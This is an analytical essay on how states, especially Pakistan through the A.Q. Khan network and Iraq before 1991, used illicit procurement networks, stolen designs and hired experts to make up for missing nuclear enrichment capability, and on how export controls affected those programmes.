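# Illicit procurement networks as substitutes for missing weapons capability

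## What it means to buy a capability one cannot build

Some states that wanted a weapon could not make every part of it and tried to buy what they lacked. A state's indigenous capability is what it can design, make and run with its own people and industry. Where that falls short and foreign governments refuse to license a sale, the state can turn to a procurement network of agents, manufacturers, shippers and front companies (firms that hide the real buyer) to obtain goods or knowledge in secret. The best-known network grew up around A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used his European contacts to equip Pakistan's uranium plant, and later sold parts and designs to Iran and Libya. Other buyers have since sought drone production lines and the chips used to train large AI models.

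Boureston and Russell argue in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* that all nine states with nuclear weapons used people, information, equipment or technology from abroad to get them. The claim is hard to dispute, but it is broad enough to cover an ally's open gift as well as a theft. They also think "grey market" may be a better name than "black market", because some of the deals use gaps in export rules without breaking any law. Many of the goods are dual-use items, with both civilian and weapons uses, and a seller may not know which use the buyer intends.

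Buying is one of four ways a new user can get a technology. *Double or Nothing* (Montgomery 2020) lists the others as begging (direct help from another government), stealing, and copying something a rival has shown to be possible. Real programmes mix these methods. Khan, for example, stole a design, and Pakistan then bought parts to build it.

What a purchase replaced depends on what the buyer could have done without it, and sometimes the purchase made less difference than it seems. China planned to use plutonium in its first bomb but switched to uranium after receiving Soviet help. According to an analysis that Montgomery cites, China could have tested its own plutonium bomb at about the same time. If so, Soviet help changed the material China used but had little effect on when it got the bomb.

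### What is for sale

The things a network can deliver differ mostly in how much work they leave for the buyer. Raw and processed materials leave nearly all of it. In 1981, US officials seized a package of zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses, on its way to a Pakistani front company. Components leave less work, and around the same time three men in Canada bought electrical inverters, which centrifuges need, and sent nine shipments to Pakistan before the authorities caught them. Buying a component spares the buyer from making it, but only until it breaks or the buyer needs more.

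A machine tool lets its owner keep making components after the supplier has gone. Iraq paid a German firm between one and two million dollars apiece for machines that could make gas cylinders as readily as missile casings. Designs can be much cheaper. Boureston and Russell report that a German engineer sold Iraq classified centrifuge blueprints for forty thousand dollars. One sale by an engineer short of work doesn't establish a market price, but the gap fits a pattern in the nuclear cases, where a lack of drawings seldom held buyers back.

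A buyer can also acquire expertise by sending its own staff abroad for training, as Pakistan did with scientists who went to the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany, or by hiring foreigners to do the work.

The most complete and helpful purchase is a whole plant, with the supplier's engineers on site to build it and teach the owners to run it. France did this for Israel with the French government's approval, in a project that involved the firm Saint-Gobain and hundreds of French employees. Even so, the Israelis struggled when France ended most of its assistance, and had to finish the most sensitive parts themselves. Montgomery points out that such deals are rare on the illicit market because a firm big enough to supply an entire system is also big enough to employ people who check export rules. Covert buyers have therefore dealt mainly with small companies and individuals, who can supply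 pieces of a system.

### Enriched uranium and the plant that makes it

Most of the older cases concern the gas centrifuge, which is used to enrich uranium. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two practical choices are plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call making this material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

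Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is a slightly heavier isotope with the same chemistry, so a plant has to separate the two by weight, a process called enrichment. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, very fast in a hollow cylinder. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, and two streams come out, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer.

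A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and cannot produce both a useful level of enrichment and a useful amount of gas. Operators therefore connect many centrifuges in a cascade, linking them in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. A working plant can need thousands. It also needs a supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the centrifuges enrich, and somewhere to make it, along with connecting pipework, vacuum equipment, electrical drives and a crew that can keep everything running.

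A centrifuge plant is small compared with the enrichment plants that came before it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares the two in a passage that the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pushed uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and drew nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria and could produce enough material for one bomb a year. Machinery for a plant that small can be bought in secret, while a plant the size of Oak Ridge is far too large, and this is much of the reason centrifuges dominate the history of nuclear smuggling.

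The Soviet record supports the usual view that the obstacle to a nuclear weapon is the material rather than the bomb itself. Soviet spies delivered partial American plans, but Montgomery notes that the availability of uranium ultimately held the project up. An American test also supports this view. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory in California picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources.

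Turning a weapon design into a working weapon is difficult, as Livermore's early history shows. When the United States founded the laboratory in 1952 as its second weapons centre, the staff had access to everything that Los Alamos, the first, had written down. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. The failures were partly due to novel designs and materials, so a buyer copying an old design would have had an easier time. Wartime physicists had also underestimated the work. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh sociologists of technology, recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. Fissile material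 is still the biggest obstacle, but people who have never done the engineering that follows tend to underrate it.

### What the seller cannot ship

The Livermore designers lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that drawings and manuals do not convey. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied it to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

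Iran's engineers had the parts and instructions for their centrifuges, but many of the machines still destroyed themselves. According to Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to throw a spinning machine off balance. An experienced centrifuge builder would have known to hand out gloves. The Iranians found this out by themselves, losing some machines and probably a few weeks.

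Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. Skills can also stop being tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on the one technician who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that laboratories can now order. Buying equipment does buy the skill when the skill has been built into it, and whether this is true of a given item can change within a couple of decades.

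The other way to get tacit knowledge is to move a person who has it. In the 1930s physicists elsewhere often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the papers its Berkeley inventors had published. When Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Carrigan, however, studied where nuclear programmes found their staff and concluded that successful ones almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own people abroad to learn and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The two findings are compatible because Tuve already ran one of the best experimental groups in his country and needed one missing skill, whereas an expert hired where no such group exists has nobody to teach.

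Tuve had what is called absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal coined the term in *Absorptive Capacity* for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it. They thought this ability depended largely on what the company already knew. For a weapons buyer, it means the staff, industry and organisation needed to use what it buys. Montgomery also includes money, schooling and a technological base.

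The states with the strongest reason to buy a weapons capability are those that cannot build it, and they are often also the least able to use what they buy. This makes it hard to judge from the record whether buying works. When such a state fails, it may be because the purchase was poor or because the state would have failed whichever route it took. Comparing buyers with non-buyers does not settle which, so one has to examine each programme to find where the purchased goods stopped being useful.

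Buyers often get stuck at integration, which is making separately obtained parts work together as one system. A part made for another system is designed around that system's materials, tolerances and the people available to repair it. Montgomery gives the example of China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter, which drew on cyber espionage, Russian and Israeli help, foreign investment and sample aircraft to take apart. Few programmes have had more outside help, but he judged in 2020 that the resulting J-20 was still inferior in stealth, engines and avionics.

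### Montgomery's four stages

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, organizes these obstacles by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages, each of which can fail in its own ways.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, sabotage, monitoring, cyber security |
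| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, low absorptive capacity |
| Integration | They alter existing systems to take it in | Complex systems, bad governance, weak motivation, no manufacturing of their own |
| Stabilization | Other actors respond, to contain or reverse the spread | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building measures |

His "integration" includes both fitting parts together and changing the organisation around them. A programme built around one way of enriching uranium may be hard to switch to another, even when the new machines are better.

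A procurement network handles diffusion, which is complete when the goods arrive. The buyer must still adopt and integrate what it bought before it gains anything. Meanwhile, other governments may notice the purchase and act on it. Montgomery thinks the resulting losses can outweigh the gain, and argues that the Khan network on balance slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

Kemp disagrees about how much the top row matters. He concludes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls can reach. If so, a state that buys one may be paying for something it could have made. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he identified knowing how to run a research and development programme as the remaining difficulty, and gave Libya as a clear example of a state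 that fell short there and Iraq as a possible one.

Kemp and Montgomery both think the real shortage is of institutions, which no smuggler sells, but they disagree about whether restricting the goods achieves much. Kemp's evidence is strong for the machine he studied, but it gives no reason to expect the same of goods that even the most advanced industries can barely make.

### Making and buying in numbers

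A weapon works only if it has every necessary part, but a state can either make or buy each one. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real programme.

Suppose a weapon has four parts, and the state's chances of making them are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the four are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0125,

or one in eighty. Now the state finds a supplier for the fourth part, with a 0.6 chance of delivery, and keeps trying to make the part at home as well. It ends up without the part only if both attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of having the part is therefore 0.64, and the chance of having all four is

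0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.08.

One purchase has multiplied the state's prospects by more than six. If it had spent the same effort on raising one of the easier parts from 0.5 to 0.8, the whole would have risen only to 0.02. This is why buyers go after the part they are worst at, and why controlling that part can be worth more than controlling the other three together.

So far the sums assume that parts fit together once the state has them. Suppose instead that the state has only a 0.2 chance of making bought and home-made parts work as one system. Then

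0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016,

and almost the entire gain has gone. With a chance of integration below about 0.16, the state would have done better never to have bought at all.

This calculation slightly understates the chance of success, because it applies the penalty even when the home-made fourth part succeeds. A state that could fall back on its own part and fit it without trouble would have a chance of 0.026. The difference between 0.016 and 0.026 is what a state gains by continuing its home effort, and a state that has reorganised its whole programme around the import no longer has that advantage.

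Procurement networks also break the assumption that parts arrive independently. Suppose a state must buy all four parts, and each has a 0.6 chance of arriving. If they come from four independent suppliers, the chance that all four arrive is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. If they all come from one network that either survives or is broken up, they arrive together or not at all, so the chance is 0.6.

The state receives an average of 2.4 of the four parts in both cases. With separate suppliers, it usually ends up with an incomplete set, which is useless if it can't make any parts itself. The single network delivers all four parts six times in ten and otherwise delivers none.

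That preference for the single network reverses once the buyer has some industry of its own. If the state could make any two missing parts itself, it would succeed about 82% of the time with separate suppliers but 60% with the network, because the network's collapse would leave it without all four parts. A buyer with no capability is therefore drawn to the network, which, unlike a set of separate suppliers, a single police operation can shut down.

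## Pakistan: buying parts for a stolen centrifuge design

Pakistan first tried to buy the technology for a bomb openly. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after the country lost its 1971 war with India. In 1973 his government began talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. France backed out in 1978, partly at American urging, and the plant remained an unfinished shell for decades. By then Pakistan was well advanced on a second route, uranium enrichment, which began with the theft of a centrifuge design.

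Khan gained access to centrifuge designs through his work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Dutch officials suspected in 1975 that he was a spy, according to the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right"* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. They still let him go home. Christopher Clary, writing for the Acronym Institute in 2004, dates his departure to 1976, while a Washington Post report quoted in Mian's *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) implies 1975.

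Along with the designs, Khan took a list of about a hundred companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Clary thinks the list may have mattered more, and there is good reason to agree, since a firm that had already made parts for Urenco had the tools and practised staff to make them again. By ordering from such a firm, Pakistan could benefit from its tacit knowledge without learning the skill, at least while the firm kept delivering. Khan later called his "intimate knowledge of various countries and their manufacturing firms" an asset.

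### A design that needed difficult parts

The stolen design was not a good one. Montgomery notes that Urenco had abandoned it before Khan took it. It joined several rotor tubes end to end with bellows, which are thin flexible joints, and it ran at supercritical speed, meaning above the first speed at which the spinning rotor bends and shakes. A short rotor can stay below that speed. A longer rotor separates more uranium but has to accelerate through one or more such speeds without breaking.

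Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, with a single rotor that stayed below those speeds. It dropped this machine in favour of Khan's plans and then had to rework the rest of its enrichment programme to match. The theft therefore determined what Pakistan needed to find abroad. For example, a single-rotor centrifuge needs no bellows because it has no rotor sections to join, and bellows were among the parts that foreign governments managed to withhold.

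Pakistani officials abroad, agents and front companies ordered the parts a piece at a time. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes Leybold Heraeus, a West German maker of vacuum equipment, and its sister companies as major suppliers to Pakistan's programme and several others. Evidence for the dates of individual sales is patchy. The best comes from British files that Craig (2014) used for his Edinburgh thesis, *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, and from American cables in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. Where the table has "by", the date is that of the document mentioning the purchase, and the order itself may be much older.

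| Date | Goods | Supplier country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Small lots of inverters | Britain | Went to Rawalpindi |
| March 1978 | Enquiry for inverters worth £2 million | Britain | Government blocked the resulting order that autumn, though some units may already have left |
| By November 1978 | Various dual-use goods | West Germany | Significant purchases went through |
| By August 1981 | Centrifuge bellows | France | 1,000 got through; France held back the rest |
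| By August 1981 | Centrifuge rotors | Switzerland | Supply stopped after an American request |
| By August 1981 | Inverters, zirconium tubes, tritium targets | West Germany | Exports stopped after repeated American requests |

The North American purchases described earlier, of zirconium and of inverters shipped through Canada, date from about 1981 as well.

### The inverter order

An inverter, or frequency changer, converts mains current into current at the high, steady frequency that a centrifuge motor needs. Factories use inverters for many other purposes, so buyers could easily claim an order was for civilian use. These other uses also kept inverters off the control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, had a "trigger list" of goods that members would sell only under international safeguards, but it covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use,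 not dual-use items.

The first warning came from the manufacturer, the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric, which had supplied the small lots of 1977. In March 1978 its managing director, E. S. Harris, went to the Department of Energy, as he had done before, to report a much bigger enquiry from Weargate Ltd, an agent for the Pakistani government. Harris pointed out that the specification resembled that of the inverters in Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst. The Pakistanis said the goods were for a textile mill.

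Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the mill. It could not spin cloth and made its products from material woven elsewhere. Burdess didn't believe the story, but he advised against stopping the sale, because a refusal would alert the Pakistanis and they would hide their next purchases better. His advice was reasonable, since London knew little about the programme beyond the orders.

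American officials were harder to convince. Joseph Nye of the State Department questioned the "quality and dependability" of the British evidence, and Craig found that a CIA study from late April 1978 apparently did not consider centrifuges, at least in the parts since released. American analysts expected Pakistan to use plutonium, and some had dismissed the idea that it had the skill to enrich uranium.

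So by the spring British officials had a fair idea of what the inverters were for, but they had no clear legal means of stopping their export. The trade secretary, Edmund Dell, told Parliament in July that Emerson's earlier sale had needed no licence because the goods were not on the control list (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978). Emerson had a firm contract for twelve large inverters at £1.25 million and refused to give it up, according to a press report summarized in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of an online digest of the Foreign Office's file.

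According to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), Emerson, which had a large order to lose, argued that a ban would achieve little. It said its customer already owned similar inverters from an earlier contract, had engineers trained to use and repair them, and had enough information to get an ordinary electronics firm to make more or to build them from bought-in components. The Foreign Office had no such interest but thought much the same. *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) reports that it accepted Pakistan could already produce inverters and that delay might be the best available outcome. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes an objection in another official letter that several countries made inverters and that a control would break contracts without stopping anyone.

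Ministers went ahead with the control, and from 9 November 1978 anyone exporting relevant inverters needed a licence, which the government meant to refuse for Pakistan. It also asked other supplier countries to follow because, as *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) explains, Britain would otherwise have lost the business to a foreign competitor and Pakistan would still have got its inverters. Spain agreed to "block all loopholes". Sweden seemed unwilling to extend its controls without more specific information. West Germany wrongly thought its existing controls were adequate, even though Pakistan had been buying there for some time.

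It is still unclear how much Emerson had shipped before the ban. Frank Allaun, the MP who had been pressing the government about the inverters, claimed in July 1979 that a third of the order had been shipped and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), the minister, Cecil Parkinson, responded by describing the licensing rules and neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. Two days earlier, Allaun had asked why the government had described a shipment that left Tilbury in August 1978 as irrelevant to the weapons programme. Parkinson replied that he could not account for a decision by the previous administration.

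British officials seem to have expected Pakistan to turn to buying parts and building its own inverters. A 1979 order extended the British export controls to parts, components and sub-assemblies, as Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) records in a reply about centrifuges and high-frequency electrical equipment. The National Security Archive states that the ban came too late and that the Pakistanis soon learned to copy and manufacture inverters, as Emerson had predicted. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) summarizes a file dated 1980 in which Emerson told the government about another possible Pakistani order. Officials discussed amending the export rules in response, presumably because the existing ones did not clearly cover the goods. Pakistan probably made some inverters while still trying to buy others, and there is no firm date for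 the change from buying to making them.

The British ban began a much longer campaign. By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 démarches, which are formal diplomatic requests, asking governments to stop particular sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who counted them, explained that the aim was to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers by forcing it to make things for itself. His agency claimed to have delayed the enrichment programme by two years, but it was assessing its own work, so the figure needs some caution. The reasoning behind the policy is sound, but applying it to inverters was disappointing because a competent electronics firm could copy one from a sample. Rotors and bellows have few uses outside centrifuges and few firms had experience of making them, so a government that stopped one supplier had a better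 chance of seriously disrupting the programme.

### What Pakistan had to learn for itself

Khan's drawings were incomplete and partly wrong. They also lacked the designers' reasons for choosing a particular material, dimension or tolerance. Those reasons matter most when something the drawings specify is unavailable. An engineer who doesn't know why a part has to be made from a certain metal can't judge whether a second-best metal will do, and must either find the exact metal, which may mean another secret purchase, or build the part with a substitute and see if it fails.

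Trained people were scarce too. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) argued in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges or nuclear weapons without extensive foreign help. They reported that the programme still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments some thirty years after it began. Khan's laboratory also competed with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which favoured plutonium, and Montgomery counts that rivalry among the things that slowed the programme.

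American officials knew most of this, but they judged Pakistan by its manufacturing ability and did not allow enough for the parts it could order. In September 1978 the State Department called the problems of centrifuge technology "enormous" and expected supplier controls to deal with Pakistan's purchases. By January 1979 US intelligence estimated that Pakistan "may soon acquire all the essential components" for a plant.

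### Help from China

Pakistan also needed a design for the bomb itself. It had started some work on one by November 1978, when the United States told other governments that it had "highly sensitive information" about that work. China is widely reported to have provided a tested design a few years later.

The evidence for this surfaced in Libya, which bought weapon documents from the Khan network and handed them to inspectors after giving up its programme in 2003. The documents include dated, handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, whom the notetakers named. The notetakers also made rude remarks about Munir Khan, the head of the rival atomic energy commission, which suggests they worked for A.Q. Khan. The drawings appear to show a warhead that China tested on a missile in 1966. Libya reportedly handed over the papers in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing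 shop. Nothing in the papers directly proves that they came from Pakistan, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

The evidence that China also supplied nuclear material is weaker. R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick reported in the Washington Post in 2009 that Chinese assistance had included weapons-grade uranium, but their main source was Khan's written account. The Wilson Center cites their article for an earlier start to Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan, in 1976. If that date is right, China was already helping when the State Department wrote in November 1978 that it did not believe China would assist a Pakistani weapons effort.

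Pakistan acquired the design, at least, in a different way from the inverters. A friendly government was teaching Pakistani staff in person, which is by far the best way to pass on the reasons behind a design, which Khan's stolen drawings left out.

### Whether buying saved time

Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple subcritical machines on their own. If the comparison is fair, the stolen plans delayed Pakistan by about four years.

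Khan gave a different account, saying that he had working prototypes within two years and was then going "at full speed" to build the plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. He liked to boast, but the two accounts can both be true. It takes years to turn a working prototype into a finished design that a factory can produce by the thousand, and missing drawings and unexplained design choices would do the most harm during that time.

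Export controls account for some of the time. But even if the American agency was right about its two-year delay, and all of it fell on the centrifuge design, Pakistan would have taken four years without interference, still twice Kemp's average. The comparison has other problems. The countries behind the average may have had better workshops than Pakistan did. Simple machines also enrich less uranium, so a plant needs more of them, and the first country to finish its design will not necessarily be the first to have enough material for a bomb.

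The obvious reply to Kemp is that Pakistan succeeded. Albright and Hinderstein point out that Khan's programme made large amounts of nuclear explosive material, which they regard as the hardest step, and they credit foreign supply with making this possible. Kemp thinks nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge unaided. Nobody can check these claims directly, because they concern what Pakistan would have done without its purchases.

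Pakistan could have bought parts and machine tools abroad for its original single-rotor centrifuge, and it would have needed fewer exotic ones. Kemp's figures are therefore a better argument against adopting Khan's stolen design than against buying abroad. Pakistan's buyers enabled it to build a design that its own industry could not have produced at the time, but a simpler design would have been easier for both the buyers and the industry.

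Buying parts also made the programme easier to detect. Kemp argues that a small centrifuge programme built at home is extremely hard to detect. Britain detected Pakistan's because Pakistan's agents asked a manufacturer for inverters that looked like the ones at Capenhurst.

### From buying to selling

Pakistan eventually replaced the P-1, which had an aluminium rotor, with the P-2, which had a stronger steel rotor and spun faster, leaving it with unwanted P-1 machines and components. Khan also had contacts, shippers and workshops across Europe and beyond that were experienced in supplying centrifuge parts discreetly. He began selling to others what he had first assembled for Pakistan. Iran became the first known major customer in 1987, followed by North Korea and Libya.

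Many of the suppliers stayed with Khan. European and South African members of the network could earn much more from exports than they had from Pakistan's own orders, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier quoted by the Independent Institute. One such supplier was Gotthard Lerch, who worked for Leybold Heraeus in the 1970s and early 1980s. Swiss authorities arrested him in 2004 over allegations that he had tried to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* finds it remarkable that American intelligence tracked Khan for more than two decades while Washington made little attempt to break up the network.

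How much the Pakistani state knew is still in dispute. Khan confessed in February 2004 and said he had acted alone. The government pardoned him conditionally and kept him under house arrest. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, accepts much of Khan's account and calls him largely a rogue actor. He argues that the sales put Pakistan in great danger for little benefit, while Khan and his associates had the money in their bank accounts, as Dawn reported. He also explains how a state could lose control of its own centrifuges. Pakistan had let its weapons laboratories act quickly and freely so that they could get around foreign controls on what they bought, and an official with that much freedom to import could also export.

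Many other experts doubt that Khan could have done all this unnoticed, and see his confession as a way of sparing the government embarrassment. Albright and Hinderstein report that the Pakistani government is thought more likely to have known of or approved Khan's dealings with North Korea than those with his other two main customers. Pakistan denies any official nuclear cooperation, and has referred to conventional weapons when discussing visits between Khan's laboratory and North Korea.

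Clary's argument from motive is reasonable, but it may fit North Korea less well than Libya, since by Pakistan's own account North Korea was cooperating with it on conventional weapons and so had something to offer in return. The argument also doesn't rule out that some officials knew and chose to leave Khan alone. They had a reason to, since he ran the plant that made the country's weapons material and a crackdown might have disrupted it. Khan's testimony could have settled some of this, but Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators interview him and allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency only to send written questions.

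## Iraq: hired experts and front companies before 1991

Iraq had nobody inside Urenco to bring home a centrifuge design, as A. Q. Khan had done for Pakistan, so it paid Germans who had worked on Urenco's machines to bring drawings to Baghdad and explain them. It was already pursuing another method of enriching uranium, which its own scientists had chosen and largely developed. The two efforts ran side by side until the 1991 war ended both, so comparing them offers a rare chance to see what hired expertise added.

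Iraq's secret procurement before 1991 is unusually well documented. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq dismantle its weapons programmes, and inspectors checked what Iraqi officials told them against the records of suppliers and governments. Albright (2001) wrote in *Preventing Illegal Exports* that no other country had revealed so much about its secret buying.

### Electromagnetic separation

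In 1981 Israel bombed the French-supplied reactor that Iraq had planned to use to make plutonium covertly. That year Iraq settled on electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. An EMIS machine turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and bends the beam with a large magnet. The heavier particles swing wider than the lighter ones, so uranium's two main isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used the method in the Second World War, and most of the details were no longer secret.

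Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the weapons programme, recommended EMIS partly because he had worked with accelerators and magnets in Europe. *EMIS Procurement*, a case study on exportcontrols.info from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, gives two more reasons. Iraqi industry could hope to make the equipment, and supplier countries had left the main pieces off their nuclear control lists.

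Making it at home still meant importing on a huge scale. Iraq began buying in 1982, and before it could produce the major parts it needed foreign machine tools, furnaces, presses and raw metal. Its position at Tarmiya, the first production plant, was roughly this when the imports stopped:

| What Tarmiya needed | Bought abroad | Made in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 tonnes of soft iron for magnets | 3,600 tonnes | About 2,000 tonnes |
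| Almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies | About 40 | Copies of imported models, using mostly imported parts |
| Copper conductors for the magnet coils | 540 of the 600 tonnes ordered | None |

When someone asked Jaffar whether Iraq could make the power supplies from scratch, he answered that it "needed a large scratch".

Iron for the magnets was one of the worst problems. A foreign contractor built a foundry in 1988, but the contract did not cover how to make iron of the required grade, and the foundry produced none until June 1990. In the meantime, Iraq bought part-finished pieces from European firms. After eight years of buying, it had a little over half the iron that one plant needed.

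A Yugoslav state company built the buildings at Tarmiya for more than $100 million, believing they would be used to make heavy military equipment. Its staff noticed that the Iraqi supervisor repeatedly had to get answers from someone else. They concluded that another company, probably a Western European one, was supplying the technology.

Iraq planned for Tarmiya to produce 10 to 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year once it was fully running in the mid-1990s, or about one bomb's worth at best. Iraq could more than triple that output by buying slightly enriched uranium and using it as the plant's starting material. Iraqi officials said they asked Brazil for about five tonnes of such material, free of international inspection, around the end of 1989, but Brazil refused.

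### The German centrifuge specialists

Iraq's centrifuge work began in 1987 under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who also ran missile and arms production. The engineers started from an old, unclassified American design but could not make its parts accurately enough. Early in 1988 they turned to H+H Metalform, a small German company that made machines for forming thin, strong tubes and was already supplying Iraq's missile builders.

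Iraq had acquired half of H+H the year before. According to Albright, the firm had seven employees and had sold about a million marks' worth of goods in 1984 when Iraq offered it a contract for 27.4 million. German banks would not lend it the money to start, so Safa al-Habobi, who directed much of Iraq's buying in Europe, provided the loan in return for half the company and half the profits for ten years. This left H+H in a poor position to refuse when Iraq later asked for help with centrifuges.

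Dietrich Hinze, one of its owners, knew little about centrifuges but could provide people who did. exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes three of them, all of whom had worked at MAN, the German company that made centrifuges for Urenco. Walter Busse had been in charge of making rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy. He had retired and, according to a former colleague, needed money to keep his son from losing his house. In the spring of 1988 Hinze took him to Baghdad, where he looked through about 120 drawings, recognised centrifuge parts among them and told the Iraqis which machines they would need to make the parts.

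Busse then recommended Bruno Stemmler, a physical chemist who felt that MAN had underpaid and underrated him. Stemmler arrived in August 1988 with a bag of classified documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. They included assembly drawings of early Urenco-type centrifuges, which were much better than the machine Iraq was struggling with. When Hinze asked whether it was dangerous to carry them, Stemmler replied that the documents were his know-how and he could do what he liked with it.

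The Iraqis could use the drawings because they had already tried to build a centrifuge. Senior engineers later said that without their work on the poor American design, the new drawings "might have looked strange". The earlier attempt had also left them with problems that a visitor could solve. As Stemmler walked up to their test stand, he heard a fault in its vacuum system, which he fixed fairly easily.

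Between September 1988 and February 1989, Iraq developed four designs from the visiting Germans' drawings and advice. Some of Busse's knowledge was out of date, and Stemmler had forgotten a good deal. The Iraqis valued Stemmler's documents more than his conversation, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not all that mattered. But they found the conversation useful too, and even a wrong answer from him helped them think a problem through.

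Paying for outside help did not get Iraq the maraging-steel rotors it wanted. H+H, which had never made rotors, agreed to make about fifty but couldn't make them accurately enough, even though its employees worked long hours and Busse, who knew what a good rotor was, advised them. Hinze eventually realised that parts of his machine were not precise enough. Busse had struggled with the same task at MAN, where his colleagues kept the first good tube as a prized object.

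So in the summer of 1989 Iraq began a parallel effort with carbon fibre and hired Stemmler's friend Karl Heinz Schaab, a former MAN technician with a small composites company. His first Iraqi contract was for car armour. According to exportcontrols.info, he later supplied 38 carbon-fibre rotors and some of the equipment to test them. He also sold the Iraqis drawings of a longer and more advanced Urenco machine for 100,000 marks. Stemmler had offered him four-fifths of the proceeds, a little over $40,000 at the exchange rate of the time, so this may be the blueprint sale that Boureston and Russell describe.

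In April 1990 Schaab helped assemble a rotor in Baghdad and try it in a mechanical test stand. He and Stemmler had supplied the design for the stand and offered to make it, but the Iraqis had built it themselves, and Schaab thought they had done it badly. It could not hold a good enough vacuum. The rotor reached half the intended speed before somebody damaged it by switching the machine off too abruptly.

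How much the Germans earned is uncertain. exportcontrols.info puts Stemmler's known payments at 150,000 marks or more, while *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation* (Bunn 2009) gives just over a million dollars. Either sum is small beside the 56 million marks that H+H earned from machine sales and commissions. The German authorities could have ended the arrangement in July 1989, when police questioned Stemmler, Busse and Hinze for a day on suspicion of spying for Iraq, but they released all three without charge and the work continued.

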